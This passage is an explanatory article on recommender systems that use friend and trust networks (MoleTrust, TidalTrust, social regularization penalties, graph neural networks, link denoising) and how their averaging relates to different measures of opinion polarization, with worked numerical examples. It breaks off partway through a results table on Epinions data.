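# Recommendation through friends and trust networks, and its effect on polarization

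## What a social recommender is and what polarization means here

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large for anyone to search. The items may be films, products, news articles, posts or accounts to follow. A social recommender makes its picks using links between people, such as friendships, follows or declarations of trust, either alongside or instead of each person's past choices. The usual method, neighbour aggregation, predicts a person's preferences by combining, most often averaging, the preferences of the people they are linked to.

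Critics worry that, because people tend to befriend those who resemble them, a system that recommends what one's friends like will reinforce each circle's tastes and opinions and deepen the divisions between circles. But averaging brings numbers closer together, and in the simplest models of opinion it brings people's views closer together too. Which effect occurs depends a good deal on what one means by polarization, and on whether the software does the averaging or people do it themselves.

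### From past choices to friends' choices

The standard way to recommend without social data is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of other people with a similar record. Tang, Hu and Liu, in *Social Recommendation*, a survey of the field, give its most common form. To predict how user $i$ would rate item $j$, the system finds the users $k$ who have rated $j$ and computes

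$$\hat R_{ij} = \bar R_i + \frac{\sum_k S_{ik}\,(R_{kj}-\bar R_k)}{\sum_k S_{ik}}$$

Here $R_{kj}$ is the rating that $k$ gave the item, $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_k$ are the two users' average ratings, and $S_{ik}$ is the similarity between their past ratings. If Ana gives films three stars on average, and two users equally similar to her each rated a new film one star above their own averages, the formula predicts that Ana will give it four stars.

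The similarity $S_{ik}$ is often hard to estimate because two users can be compared only on items they have both rated. In commercial systems, often fewer than 1% of the possible ratings exist, so most pairs of users share few items or none. A new user has rated nothing, so the system can't calculate their similarity to anyone, which is one form of the cold-start problem. A list of friends avoids both difficulties, because someone who joins a site and names five trusted reviewers can receive recommendations before rating anything. Hassan and McCrickard (2019), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Social Recommender Systems*, trace the demand for trust data to this scarcity of ratings and point out that it came with the assumption that people connect with others like themselves.

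According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from networks, friends' data helps most for users with little history. But Tang and colleagues observe that people with few ratings also tend to have few links to other users, so the users who most need this data are often the hardest to help.

Links also differ in what they mean. A Facebook friendship is mutual. Following an account on X (formerly Twitter) goes one way, and the follower may not trust the account's owner. Epinions, a product-review site, let members add reviewers to a "Circle of Trust". Declarations like these form a trust network, a directed graph in which a link from A to B records that A trusts B's judgement. The meaning of declared trust also depends on the setting. On a review site it mostly means agreeing with someone about products, while on a file-sharing network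 it means finding them reliable. Most of the successful systems in Tang and colleagues' survey used trust links, and they warn that this success may not extend to systems that use friendships or follows.

### Why a friend's taste might predict one's own

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form links, while social influence makes people who are already linked more alike. Either would make a friend's rating informative, but the two are hard to tell apart in recorded data.

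Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him. He might also say yes because they became friends over a shared love of jumping off bridges, or over roller-coasters, which both enjoy on account of a thrill-seeking streak that no dataset records. Or both may be standing on a bridge that is falling down. (Their list has six explanations, one of them a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling.)

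Ian's unrecorded temperament affects both whom Ian befriends and what Ian does. Joey's behaviour yesterday is a clue to Joey's temperament, their friendship makes Joey's temperament a clue to Ian's, and Ian's temperament predicts what Ian does today. Joey's past behaviour therefore correlates with Ian's present behaviour even if Joey has no influence on Ian, and controlling for more of either one's recorded history does not remove the correlation. Shalizi and Thomas proved that researchers cannot determine the size of the influence from observational data unless they make strong assumptions or measure the hidden trait. They discuss a careful study by Aral and colleagues, who matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics before comparing those whose contacts had adopted a new product with those whose contacts had not. If any other trait shaped both friendship and adoption, its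 effect would still be mistaken for influence. The collapsing bridge illustrates a separate problem, shared surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) ranks with homophily as a nearly universal source of false findings.

The reason friends agree doesn't matter much for prediction, since a friend's rating is useful either way, but it matters a great deal for polarization. If friends agree only because similar people become friends (homophily), a recommender that draws on them is working with divisions that already exist. If they agree because they influence each other, showing people more of their friends' choices could itself change what they think.

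How much do friends agree in the first place? Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Low Homophily in Social Recommendation*, divided the number of items that both members of a linked pair had chosen by the number that either had chosen:

$$h_{ij} = \frac{|V_i \cap V_j|}{|V_i \cup V_j|}$$

Two friends with twenty favourite artists each and four in common would score 4/36, or 0.11. Across the links in data from LastFM (music), Douban (a Chinese review site) and Yelp (local businesses), the average score was about 0.1 or less, and most links scored close to zero. Tang and colleagues cite a finding that a user's friends overlap by less than 10% with an equally long list of the users whose ratings are most similar. Friends could still be more alike than strangers, which is all that homophily requires. Low overlap in restaurants is also weak evidence about politics, where friends may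 be far more alike. Still, a recommender that averages over a user's friends is averaging over people whose tastes differ from the user's. The mismatch is large enough that Wang and Xiao (2025), in *Contrastive Learning Augmented Social Recommendations*, separately model the interests that appear only in a user's social links and those that appear only in behaviour.

### Four uses of the social graph

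The simplest way to use the social graph, the network of links between users, is to weight other people's ratings. In the formula above, $S_{ik}$ now reflects friendship or trust, so friends' ratings count for more or are the only ones that count.

A system can also use the graph to constrain a learned model. Many recommenders represent each user's tastes as a short list of numbers fitted to past ratings. Social regularization penalizes differences between a user's numbers and those of their friends during fitting, which makes them more similar. In both uses, the recommended item can come from anywhere in the catalogue.

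In a feed, by contrast, the graph may supply the candidate posts. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts WeChat, where the feed is mostly posts by a user's contacts and some advertising, with TikTok and YouTube, where a ranking system chooses what to show using signals that include past engagement and social proximity. A feed like WeChat's needs no averaging, because the user's choice of friends already determines most of what can appear.

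Link recommendation, finally, means suggesting people to befriend or follow rather than items to consume. It changes the graph on which the other uses depend. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) centres on a dilemma for the designer, who can introduce people who agree, which keeps friction low, or people who disagree, which exposes each to the other's view.

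A filter bubble forms when personalization narrows the range of views that reaches a person. An echo chamber is a densely connected group of like-minded people who get most of their content from one another. A feed of friends' posts can be both at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing the software causes. Usage is also loose. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) covers 129 studies. Some of their underlying concepts concern who associates with whom, and others concern the variety of content people see.

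### Measuring polarization

"Polarization" is used even more loosely. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguished nine things that writers have meant by it. For any two of the nine, one can construct a case where the first increases while the second stays the same or falls. They also separate being polarized, a condition at one moment, from polarizing, a change over time, since a bitterly divided population may be slowly converging.

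Opinion spread is the variance of opinions across the whole population. For $n$ people with opinions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and average $\bar x$,

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

Musco and colleagues call this quantity polarization, without the division by $n$, and so does *Towards Consensus* (2022).

Disagreement across links is the summed squared difference of opinion between linked people. With $E$ the set of links and $w_{ij}$ the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$,

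$$D = \sum_{(i,j)\in E} w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Group separation is the distance between the groups' average opinions relative to the variation inside each group. For two groups with averages $m_A$ and $m_B$, and a standard deviation $s$ of opinions around their own group's average,

$$G = \frac{|m_A-m_B|}{s}$$

It rises when the groups' averages move apart, and also when members of each group move closer to an average that has not changed. Bramson and colleagues think the US Congress has become more polarized mainly in the second way, with members voting more consistently with their party while the party lines shifted little.

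If nobody has defined the groups beforehand, an algorithm can find clusters in the opinions themselves. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) does this and scores each person by $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the person's average distance to others in the same cluster and $b$ is their average distance to the nearest other cluster. An average score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart.

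These measures can disagree completely about the same people. Take six people whose opinions on some policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in one group and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in the other. Each is friends with the two other members of the same group and with nobody else, and every link has strength 1. Disagreement across links is 0.03, almost nothing, because no one has a friend who thinks very differently. Yet the group averages are 0.70 apart and the standard deviation inside the groups is 0.05, so group separation is 14. (The clustering score is 0.90.)

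If opinions stay the same but the friendships are rearranged so that each person has two friends, both in the opposite group, disagreement across links rises to 2.97. Alternatively, the original friendships could stay in place while everyone moves halfway towards their own group's average, as people might if they listened only to their friends.

| Situation | Opinion spread | Disagreement across links | Group separation |
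|---|---|---|---|
| Friends only within groups | 0.124 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Same opinions, friends only across groups | 0.124 | 2.97 | 14 |
| Friends only within groups, after everyone moves halfway to the group average | 0.123 | 0.0075 | 28 |

After that last change, researchers could correctly report three different results for polarization, depending on how they measured it. It would have fallen by three quarters if they measured disagreement across links, fallen by about 1% if they measured opinion spread, and doubled if they measured group separation.

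Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, chose disagreement across links as their main measure but acknowledged that two dense, opposed factions with few links between them would score low. As an alternative, they offer the sum of squared differences in opinion over all pairs of people, linked or not. This equals opinion spread multiplied by $n^2$, so it rises with the distance between two camps but falls slightly when opinions within each camp converge. Wang and colleagues' formula for polarization averages the distance between connected users' opinions. By that formula, the six people are about ten times as polarized when all their friends are in the opposite group, though Wang and colleagues add a second condition, that the network break up into communities.

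Which friendship a system should recommend depends on whether the goal is to reduce disagreement between friends or the overall spread of opinions. Musco and colleagues give the example of three people with initial opinions 0, 0 and 1, and a system that may suggest one friendship. Each friend then settles on an average of their own initial opinion and the other's current one. Connecting the two who agree leaves all opinions unchanged, so disagreement across links is zero and the squared distances from the average opinion add up to 0.667. Connecting one of them to the dissenter moves the opinions to 1/3, 0 and 2/3. This lowers the sum of squared distances to 0.222 but raises disagreement across links to 0.111, since the two friends differ. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) makes the general point that minimizing disagreement alone may produce consensus only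 within each group, and minimizing opinion spread need not make disagreement small.

Two further measures concern the recommendations and their recipients. List diversity is the average dissimilarity between the items recommended to one person. For a list of $k$ items, with $d(a,b)$ the dissimilarity of items $a$ and $b$,

$$L = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b} d(a,b)$$

How diverse a list is depends largely on $d$. A list that covers cookery, football and jazz is diverse by topic but may still contain only one side of a political argument.

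User welfare, or how well off the system leaves its users, has no agreed formula. Schüepp and colleagues come closest to one with a satisfaction score equal to minus the average distance between a user's opinion and the content that user consumes. Under this score, the best possible feed repeats the user's own view and any more distant content counts as a loss, which is a strong assumption. Hassan and McCrickard cite 2005 work by Ziegler and colleagues in which field-trial participants rated diversified lists higher for quality, even though such lists can be statistically less accurate.

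### Averaging in the software and averaging in the mind

A social recommender might average the ratings that Ana's friends gave a documentary and use the result to decide whether to include it in her list of recommendations. Producing the list does not change Ana's opinions, and the list won't change them if she scrolls past it. The question about this kind of averaging is whether it narrows each person's list and whether it makes the lists of different groups more different.

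Ana may then do some averaging of her own. In a model that Wang and colleagues set out, a person's opinion $b$ moves some fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $\mu$, the average position of what that person sees:

$$b(t+1) = b(t) + \eta\,\bigl(\mu(t)-b(t)\bigr)$$

If $\eta$ is 0, even the most one-sided feed has no effect on her opinion, and if $\eta$ is 1, she adopts the feed's average. But she may not move towards the average at all. If she gives more weight to evidence that confirms her present view than to evidence against it, which is called biased assimilation, a balanced feed can leave her more extreme than before. The software's formula does not specify how people respond to their feeds.

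The two kinds of averaging are easy to confuse because both are weighted averages over the same neighbours. Schüepp and colleagues distinguish them, noting that earlier social recommenders use neighbours' opinions to predict what a user will like, whereas their own system uses the network to choose content that will shift opinions over time. Tests on recorded ratings can address only the question about lists. To learn how the lists affect people, a researcher has to run an experiment or assume a value for $\eta$.

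## How friend and trust links enter a recommendation

The earliest social recommenders averaged other people's ratings and weighted each rating by trust. Later systems average the numbers that represent people's tastes, either through a penalty during training or through the layers of a neural network. This can make the system's representations of friends more alike, whereas a weighted average of ratings leaves its record of each friend unchanged.

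### Passing trust along a chain

Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, collected data on 49,290 members of Epinions, who on average had declared trust in about ten others. Ten people will rarely have reviewed the particular camera or film a member wants to know about. Trust propagation lets the system use reviews from more people by estimating how far the member should trust a stranger, based on what the people she trusts have declared about that stranger.

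The estimate assumes that trust carries over from one link to the next, which is reasonable only within one subject. Victor, De Cock and Cornelis point out in *Trust and Recommendations* that if Jane trusts Alice to cut hair and Alice trusts John to fix bicycles, Jane has no reason to trust John with either job. But if Jane trusts Alice to know a good hairdresser and Alice vouches for Mariah, Jane has a reason to trust Mariah. Even then, it isn't clear how much Jane should trust her. With links of 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying gives 0.35, taking the weaker link gives 0.5, and a stricter rule from fuzzy logic gives 0.2. Distrust is even harder to carry across links. If Ana distrusts Dev and Dev distrusts Elif, Ana might trust Elif as the enemy of her enemy, distrust Elif too, or draw no conclusion. Victor and colleagues found no agreement on which rule to use.

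MoleTrust, Massa and Avesani's algorithm, computes Ana's trust in other users in two steps. It first sorts them by distance: the people Ana trusts directly are at distance 1, the people they trust are at distance 2, and so on. It keeps only the links that lead one step further from her. This removes every cycle, so the algorithm needs to visit each user only once. It then works outwards. The trust of Ana, written $a$, in a more distant user $u$ is

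$$t_{a,u} = \frac{\sum_{v} t_{a,v}\,t_{v,u}}{\sum_{v} t_{a,v}}$$

The sum runs over the users $v$ who are one step closer to Ana than $u$ is and who have declared how much they trust $u$. Each declaration counts in proportion to Ana's trust in the person who made it. MoleTrust ignores declarations from anyone whose score is below a threshold, 0.6 in the published experiments, and stops at a preset distance from Ana.

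To predict Ana's rating of an item, the system puts these trust scores in place of the similarities in the collaborative filtering formula.

Suppose Ana trusts Ben at 0.9, Carla at 0.6 and Dev at 0.3. She doesn't know Elif, but Ben trusts Elif at 0.8, Carla at 0.5 and Dev at 1. Elif also trusts Ben. MoleTrust discards Elif's link to Ben, because it leads back towards Ana, and ignores Dev's enthusiasm for Elif, because Dev's own score is below 0.6. Ana's trust in Elif is then

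$$\frac{0.9\times 0.8 + 0.6\times 0.5}{0.9+0.6} = 0.68$$

Of these people, only Ben and Elif have rated a certain film. Ben gave it 3 stars, half a star below his average, and Elif gave it 5, which is 1.5 above hers. Ana's own average is 3, so the prediction is

$$3 + \frac{0.9\times(-0.5) + 0.68\times 1.5}{0.9+0.68} \approx 3.36$$

Jennifer Golbeck ran FilmTrust, a site whose members scored their acquaintances' taste in films from 1 to 10. She found that short chains of acquaintances and chains of high trust gave the best estimates. Her algorithm, TidalTrust, therefore searches no further than the nearest people who have rated the item. It measures each chain to them by its weakest link and uses the strength of the strongest chain as the threshold for whose opinion counts. It then predicts the user's rating as the trust-weighted mean of the raw ratings, without correcting for generous or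 harsh raters.

In Ana's case the search stops at Ben, and TidalTrust predicts his 3 stars. If Ben had not seen the film, the search would continue to Elif. The chain through Ben has a strength of 0.8 and the chain through Carla 0.5, so only Ben's opinion would count and TidalTrust would predict Elif's 5 stars. MoleTrust would predict 4.5. In both methods, when only one person has rated the item, the trust score cancels out because it is in both the numerator and the denominator, so a barely trusted rater has as much effect as a fully trusted one.

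MoleTrust and TidalTrust are both local trust metrics, so they can score Elif differently for Ana and for Ben. A global metric, such as Google's PageRank, gives everyone the same score for Elif. The distance limit also affects how personal a local metric is. On Epinions, according to Massa and Avesani, an average member could reach about 400 people with a limit of 2, about 4,400 with a limit of 3, and about 16,300, a third of the members in the data, with a limit of 4. A higher limit lets the system predict more ratings, but less accurately. It probably also weakens the concern about closed circles, since the average includes so many people from outside them.

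Many of these techniques have had little suitable data in practice. Epinions recorded only whether one member trusted another, not how much, so thresholds and strongest chains make no difference there. With such data, Massa's method sets a person's trust score by distance alone. Other researchers did not use declared trust at all. O'Donovan and Smyth counted how often a person's past ratings would have correctly predicted other people's and called the percentage trust, so a system built on their measure may have no social links. Massa and Avesani object that this is closer to a measure of competence, or a kind of overall similarity.

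### Penalties that pull friends together

The short list of numbers that stands for a user's tastes, $U_i$, usually comes from matrix factorization, which also gives each item $j$ a list $V_j$ of the same length. The predicted rating is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, usually adjusted for generous users and popular items. Training adjusts the entries until the predictions come close to the known ratings. Nobody chooses what each entry stands for, but one may turn out to track, say, a liking for horror films.

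SoRec (2008) added friends by factorizing the ratings and the social links together, with the same set of numbers for each user in both. Those numbers then had to account for the user's friendships as well as their ratings. Jamali and Ester's SocialMF (2010) instead penalized any gap during training between a user's numbers and the average of the numbers of the people that user trusted. In 2011, Hao Ma and colleagues argued that friendship differs from trust and needs its own treatment. They weighted each friend by how similar the two people's past ratings were, and offered a second form of penalty that compares a user with each friend separately. TrustSVD (2015) used the scores people gave, as well as which items they had rated and whom they trusted.

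Sacharidis (2019), in *Diversity and Novelty in Social-Based Collaborative Filtering*, writes the two forms of penalty side by side. For a user $u$ with $n$ friends, whose numbers average to $\bar U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v U_v$, the average penalty is

$$A_u = \lVert U_u - \bar U\rVert^2$$

and the pairwise penalty is

$$B_u = \sum_{v} \lVert U_u - U_v\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is squared distance and $v$ runs over the friends. They look like two ways of asking for the same thing. To see how they differ, split each gap in the pairwise penalty into two parts, from the user to the friends' average and from there to the friend:

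$$U_u - U_v = (U_u - \bar U) + (\bar U - U_v)$$

Squaring this and adding up over the friends gives three terms. The middle one is twice the inner product of $(U_u-\bar U)$ with $\sum_v(\bar U - U_v)$. That sum is zero, because deviations from an average always cancel. What remains is

$$B_u = n\,A_u + \sum_{v} \lVert U_v - \bar U\rVert^2$$

The pairwise penalty is $n$ times the average penalty, plus the spread among Ana's friends. The spread does not depend on Ana's own numbers, so the only way to reduce it is to make her friends more like one another.

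If each person is represented by a single number, with Ana at 0.5 and her two friends at 0.2 and 0.8, the average penalty is zero because Ana is at her friends' average. The pairwise penalty is $0.09+0.09=0.18$, and moving Ana in either direction would increase it. If the friends were instead at 0.6 and 1.0, both penalties would pull Ana upwards, the pairwise one twice as hard. Ana's average penalty would pull both friends down equally, leaving the gap between them at 0.4, but her pairwise penalty would pull the friend at 1.0 five times as hard as the friend at 0.6, so the gap would shrink. The pairwise penalty therefore makes the system treat two circles as more alike when someone has friends in both.

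Each friend also has their own penalty. In a connected network of mutual friends, the total of either penalty is zero only when everyone has the same numbers. This doesn't happen, because identical numbers would predict people's ratings badly. People who have rated a lot therefore stay near the position their ratings imply, while a newcomer with no ratings ends up close to the average of their friends. When most links are between members of the same group, most of the pull is also between members of the same group.

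Researchers still use these penalties. *PADER* (2026), a method for social recommendation without pooling users' data, divides its pairwise penalty by the number of friends. By the identity above, the result equals the average penalty plus the friends' mean squared distance from their own average. The division stops a user with 200 friends from being pulled 200 times as hard as a user with one friend, but the penalty still compresses the friend group.

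In Sacharidis's tests on film ratings, pairwise penalties led to less varied recommendations than no penalty, and average penalties led to more varied ones. The compression might help explain this. But all the versions used the same regularization strength, at which the pairwise penalty pulls each user $n$ times as hard as the average penalty does, so some of the difference may come from the amount of social pull rather than its form.

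### Averaging in layers

A graph neural network does the averaging as part of the prediction. GraphRec and DiffNet, both from 2019, established the approach. GraphRec builds one summary of a user from the items they have chosen and another from their friends, then joins the two. DiffNet passes preferences along social links repeatedly to imitate how influence spreads through a population. SocialLGN later used a simpler form of averaging, applying it to both the friendship network and the record of who chose what, then combining the results.

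Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Matters*, use a version that puts friends and items into a single network, so that Ana has links both to her friends and to the items she has chosen. As in matrix factorization, every user and item starts with a list of numbers. Written out for one user $u$, a propagation step is

$$p_u^{(l+1)} = \sum_{v\in F_u}\frac{p_v^{(l)}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} + \sum_{i\in C_u}\frac{q_i^{(l)}}{\sqrt{d_u d_i}}$$

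Here $F_u$ is the set of $u$'s friends, and $C_u$ is the set of items $u$ has chosen. The numbers $p$ and $q$ represent each user and item after $l$ steps, and $d$ is the number of links a user or item has. If all users and items had the same number of links, the formula would be a plain average over neighbours. When they differ, the square roots give well-connected neighbours less weight, so a friend with 100 times as many links as another counts for a tenth as much.

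Each step is one layer of the network. After one layer, Ana's numbers reflect her friends and her own choices. A second layer adds her friends' friends, her friends' choices, and strangers who chose the same things she did. A third adds those strangers' other choices, so the system can connect Ana to a book through people she has never met. This is much of the method's appeal when most users have few ratings. After the last layer, the system averages each user's numbers over all the layers, including the starting values, and scores each item by the inner product of the user's numbers and the item's.

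Adding more layers eventually makes recommendations worse, because repeated averaging shrinks the differences between users, a problem called over-smoothing. If three people in a chain have tastes of 0, 0.5 and 1, and at each step everyone takes the plain average of their own taste and their direct neighbours', their tastes become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 after one step and about 0.44, 0.5 and 0.56 after three. The gap between the two ends halves at each step. According to *SGMT* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), over-smoothing and the computation that more layers require keep most such recommenders to three layers.

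The propagation formula above behaves in much the same way, except that some people keep larger numbers than others. Suppose the network is connected and contains at least one triangle, such as two friends who chose the same film. As layers are added, the numbers for every person and item approach one shared list, scaled by the square root of how many links that person or item has. The final layer alone would then rank items identically for every user, with the most popular at the top. Averaging in the earlier layers, as Yang and colleagues do, preserves some of the differences.

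Only the system's estimates of people's tastes converge here, not the tastes themselves. Over-smoothing taken to the limit would make different groups' recommendations more alike, the opposite of what critics of social recommenders fear. A system with three layers is far from that limit, and its estimates will usually become similar for people in the same densely connected circle sooner than for people in different circles.

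### Choosing which links count

All these methods rely on a friend's taste being informative, and often it isn't. Jiang and colleagues found that most linked pairs have almost no choices in common. In Yang and colleagues' tests, four graph networks that used friends ranked books on Douban slightly less well than LightGCN, a similar network that used only people's past choices. Much recent work therefore tries to identify which links to use. In *Robust Preference-Guided Denoising for Graph based Social Recommendation*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023) improved three existing recommenders by removing 10% to 40% of the links.

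No dataset marks which friendships are irrelevant to taste, so there is nothing to check the pruning against. Yang and colleagues address this with Social Graph Invariant Learning (SGIL), which creates several altered versions of the social network and trains one set of numbers representing users and items to predict well on all of them. A prediction that relies on a link that is strong in one version and weak in another will do well in the first and badly in the second, and training discourages such uneven performance.

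To make a version, a small neural network takes the numbers of each pair of linked users and produces a probability that their link matters. A random draw based on that probability then raises or lowers the link's weight. The draw yields a value between 0 and 1 instead of a strict yes or no, because training needs quantities that change smoothly. Every existing link also keeps a base weight of 0.5, so SGIL reweights links but never fully cuts them. Each version has its own small network, so the versions differ in which links they favour.

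SGIL then runs three layers of propagation on each version and computes a loss, which is low when the items a person actually chose score higher than other items. With $K$ versions and losses $L_1,\dots,L_K$, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_K)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much consistency matters. Suppose one set of user numbers produces losses of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42 on three versions, and another produces 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Both average 0.40, but the variance of the second is 25 times as large, so SGIL prefers the first.

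The small networks could satisfy this formula by producing nearly identical versions. To prevent this, SGIL adjusts them in the opposite direction at regular intervals, making the variance as large as possible, and then resumes ordinary training. The networks therefore have to keep finding patterns of links on which the current predictions disagree. For the final recommendations, SGIL averages each user's numbers over all the versions, usually fewer than five.

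SGIL ranked items better than ten other methods on data from Douban, Yelp and Epinions. On NDCG, a score for placing the items people chose near the top of a list of 20, it beat the same graph network without SGIL by 27%, 21% and 17%. Part of the gain on Douban and Yelp comes from SGIL's new loss function, not its treatment of links. When Yang and colleagues tested the network with the new loss but only the original social links, it achieved about 60% of the gain on Douban, nearly half on Yelp and none on Epinions. They also added fake friendships to the data, which is a better test of how SGIL handles links. Every method got worse, but SGIL's lead over the basic network grew to about 28% at the highest level of noise.

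Other methods add links as well as removing them. Yang, Zang and colleagues, in *DRSoRec*, a 2026 conference paper, want to discard links that come from misclicks, bots and passing contacts, and to supply links between like-minded people who have never connected. One part of their system computes a similarity $\tilde S_{uv}$ for every pair of users, linked or not, by comparing their numbers in several ways and averaging the results. It sets any similarity below a threshold to zero, to give $\hat S_{uv}$, and blends the result with the original network $S$:

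$$S'_{uv} = \mu S_{uv} + (1-\mu)\hat S_{uv}$$

A second part scores each existing link and drops the lowest-scoring share. The paper justifies this by noting that a person may follow some friends' taste in books and other friends' taste in films. But a link's score depends only on the two users, not on the item, so the same friends count most whatever the system is recommending.

This kind of repair matters for polarization because it reduces the weight of links between people the system considers dissimilar and adds links between people it considers similar. The system then averages over a network with more homophily than the one people made for themselves. Ana keeps her unlike-minded friend, but that friend's choices have less effect on what she sees. This may do no harm if the data are restaurant reviews, but if they are news articles, the weakened link might have been her main route to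 another point of view.

*SGMT* uses no friend links. It creates its own "social" links between people who have chosen some of the same items, provided that the number in common lies between a lower and an upper limit. This is meant to avoid over-smoothing, since two users whom a conventional network could connect only through four layers may be two steps apart along the new links. Because these links record similar behaviour, not friendship or trust, a system of this kind has more in common with ordinary collaborative filtering than with a friends' feed, even though it appears in the same literature.

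Diffusion models, best known for generating images, offer another way to clean social data. During training, the software adds random noise to data in small steps and learns to reverse each step. It can then remove noise that was already in the data. *RecDiff* (2024) applies this to the numbers that summarize each user's social position, without changing the links. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Social Network Refinement with Diffusion Models for Robust Social Recommendation*, remove links that seem not to reflect shared interests and add others for people who have few. The survey *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a third approach, in which the software adds noise to a user's numbers and then uses their social connections to help remove it.

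Recent work has also returned to using declared distrust. *Signed-Graph Recommendation as Structural Consistency Maximization* (2026) presents a system that keeps positive and negative links separate and alternates between revising the network and relearning the numbers that represent users. Its typical error on Epinions ratings fell from 0.484 with no revision to 0.440 after four rounds. Revising the network only once, before training, reduced the error to about 0.454.

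*ConnectionMind* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system deployed at Meta in which a language model searches for a path from a user to a video, with hardly any averaging over friends. The path may run through a friend who watched the video, a group where someone shared it, a page the user follows, or a stranger with similar habits. The full network is far too large for a model to read, so the system first samples a small neighbourhood around the user. The model then reads short text descriptions of the people, pages and videos there, and chooses step by step which links to follow. Engineers first trained it to reproduce the shortest paths to videos that people had gone on to watch or otherwise engage with. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends mostly on whether the model finds such videos.

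Only the most active 5–10% of users get recommendations directly from the language model. Everyone else gets them within milliseconds from a small graph neural network trained to imitate the language model's choice of paths. In a trial on tens of millions of users, the system raised video watch time by 0.43%.

Han and colleagues chose this design because of a pattern in Meta's records, for which they give no figures. The videos a user engages with overlap mainly with those of a few friends, pages and groups, and this set of sources changes little over time. A model rewarded for finding videos the user will engage with should therefore tend to return to those few sources and pass over the rest.

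## Accuracy, diversity and disputed reviewers in tests on recorded ratings

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the ratings people have already given and having the software predict them from the rest. Some hide one rating at a time, and others hide a tenth or a fifth of the data. If Ana gave a camera 4 stars and the system predicts 3.4, the error is 0.6, and the mean absolute error is the average of these errors. Many methods can't predict a rating when none of the people they rely on has rated the item, so researchers also report coverage, the share of hidden ratings for which a method produces a prediction. Researchers can test predictions of trust the same way, by hiding Ana's statement that she trusts Ben and checking whether it can be inferred from the rest of the network.

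Nobody sees the recommendations in a test on recorded ratings, so it can't show how people would respond to them, or what happens once a system starts learning from choices it has influenced. A recommendation can also count as correct only if the person happened to come across the item, so a film from outside Ana's circle that she would have loved counts as a mistake if she never heard of it. And if the site was already showing her what her friends liked, her friends will seem to predict her taste better than they do.

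### Reviewers who divide opinion

Epinions members could trust or block reviewers. In 2005 Massa and Avesani analysed about 841,000 of these judgements. Of the 84,601 people who had received at least one, 17,090 (about 20%) had been trusted by at least one member and blocked by at least one other. This is a generous definition of disagreement, since it includes a reviewer whom 199 people trust and one person blocks.

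Suppose a global trust metric gives a reviewer the single score $s$, from 0 for distrust to 1 for trust. If a share $p$ of the judges trust the reviewer, the average error of that score is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

When $p$ is one half, the average error is 0.5 for any value of $s$, so no global metric can do better on a reviewer who splits opinion evenly. For the reviewer with one opponent among 200 judges, a score of 1 has an average error of 0.005. Most of the harm from using a global metric therefore falls on the minority of reviewers who are seriously disputed.

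MoleTrust, the local metric, had an error below 0.5 on the evenly split reviewers. This was possible only because judges who are close together in the trust network tend to take the same side. If supporters and opponents were scattered at random, the people a judge trusts would give no clue to that judge's side. The result is therefore evidence that Epinions had something like camps, at least over disputed reviewers. It doesn't show how the camps formed or whether they were hardening.

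Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust metrics on controversial users*, drew a broader lesson from the Epinions data: global trust metrics could lead to one cultural extreme, a tyranny of the majority, and local ones to the other, echo chambers. *Trust It Forward* (Massa, 2012) presented this as a problem for designers. A reputation system that weights all perspectives equally may amount to majority rule, while one that counts only the opinions of similar users may leave like-minded people reinforcing each other's views.

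The arithmetic supports the worry about majorities. If 70% of judges trust a reviewer, the score with the lowest average error is 1, which is simply the majority's verdict, and it is completely wrong for the other 30%. (This depends on how one counts errors. Squaring them first would make 0.7 the best score, a compromise that matches nobody's view.)

The data provide much less evidence about echo chambers, because no Epinions member ever read MoleTrust's scores. The test also treats whatever a person already thinks as the right answer. A metric with a perfect score would therefore agree with every judgement its users had made, which is similar to how someone worried about echo chambers might describe one.

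### New users and disputed products

Massa and Avesani also used Epinions to predict product ratings, this time without the block lists, which the site kept private. On Epinions, 45% of ratings were 5 stars, so a program that always predicted 5 was off by only about one star on average. Predicting each product's average rating gave an error of 0.821, slightly better than standard collaborative filtering at 0.843. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings in which every user has rated at least 20 films, collaborative filtering was clearly more accurate, with an error of 0.730 compared with 0.815 for average ratings.

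It did badly on Epinions because 53% of members had rated fewer than five products, which left too little to compare. The table gives results for these new users, for disputed products (those whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.5) and for dissenters, whom Massa and Avesani call "black sheep" and whose ratings were, on average, more than one star away from the product's mean rating. The errors are averages over users, so a few people with hundreds of ratings don't dominate.

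| Whose ratings the system uses | New users who get any prediction | Error for new users | Error on disputed products | Error for dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar past ratings | 2.9% | 1.173 | 1.503 | 1.407 |
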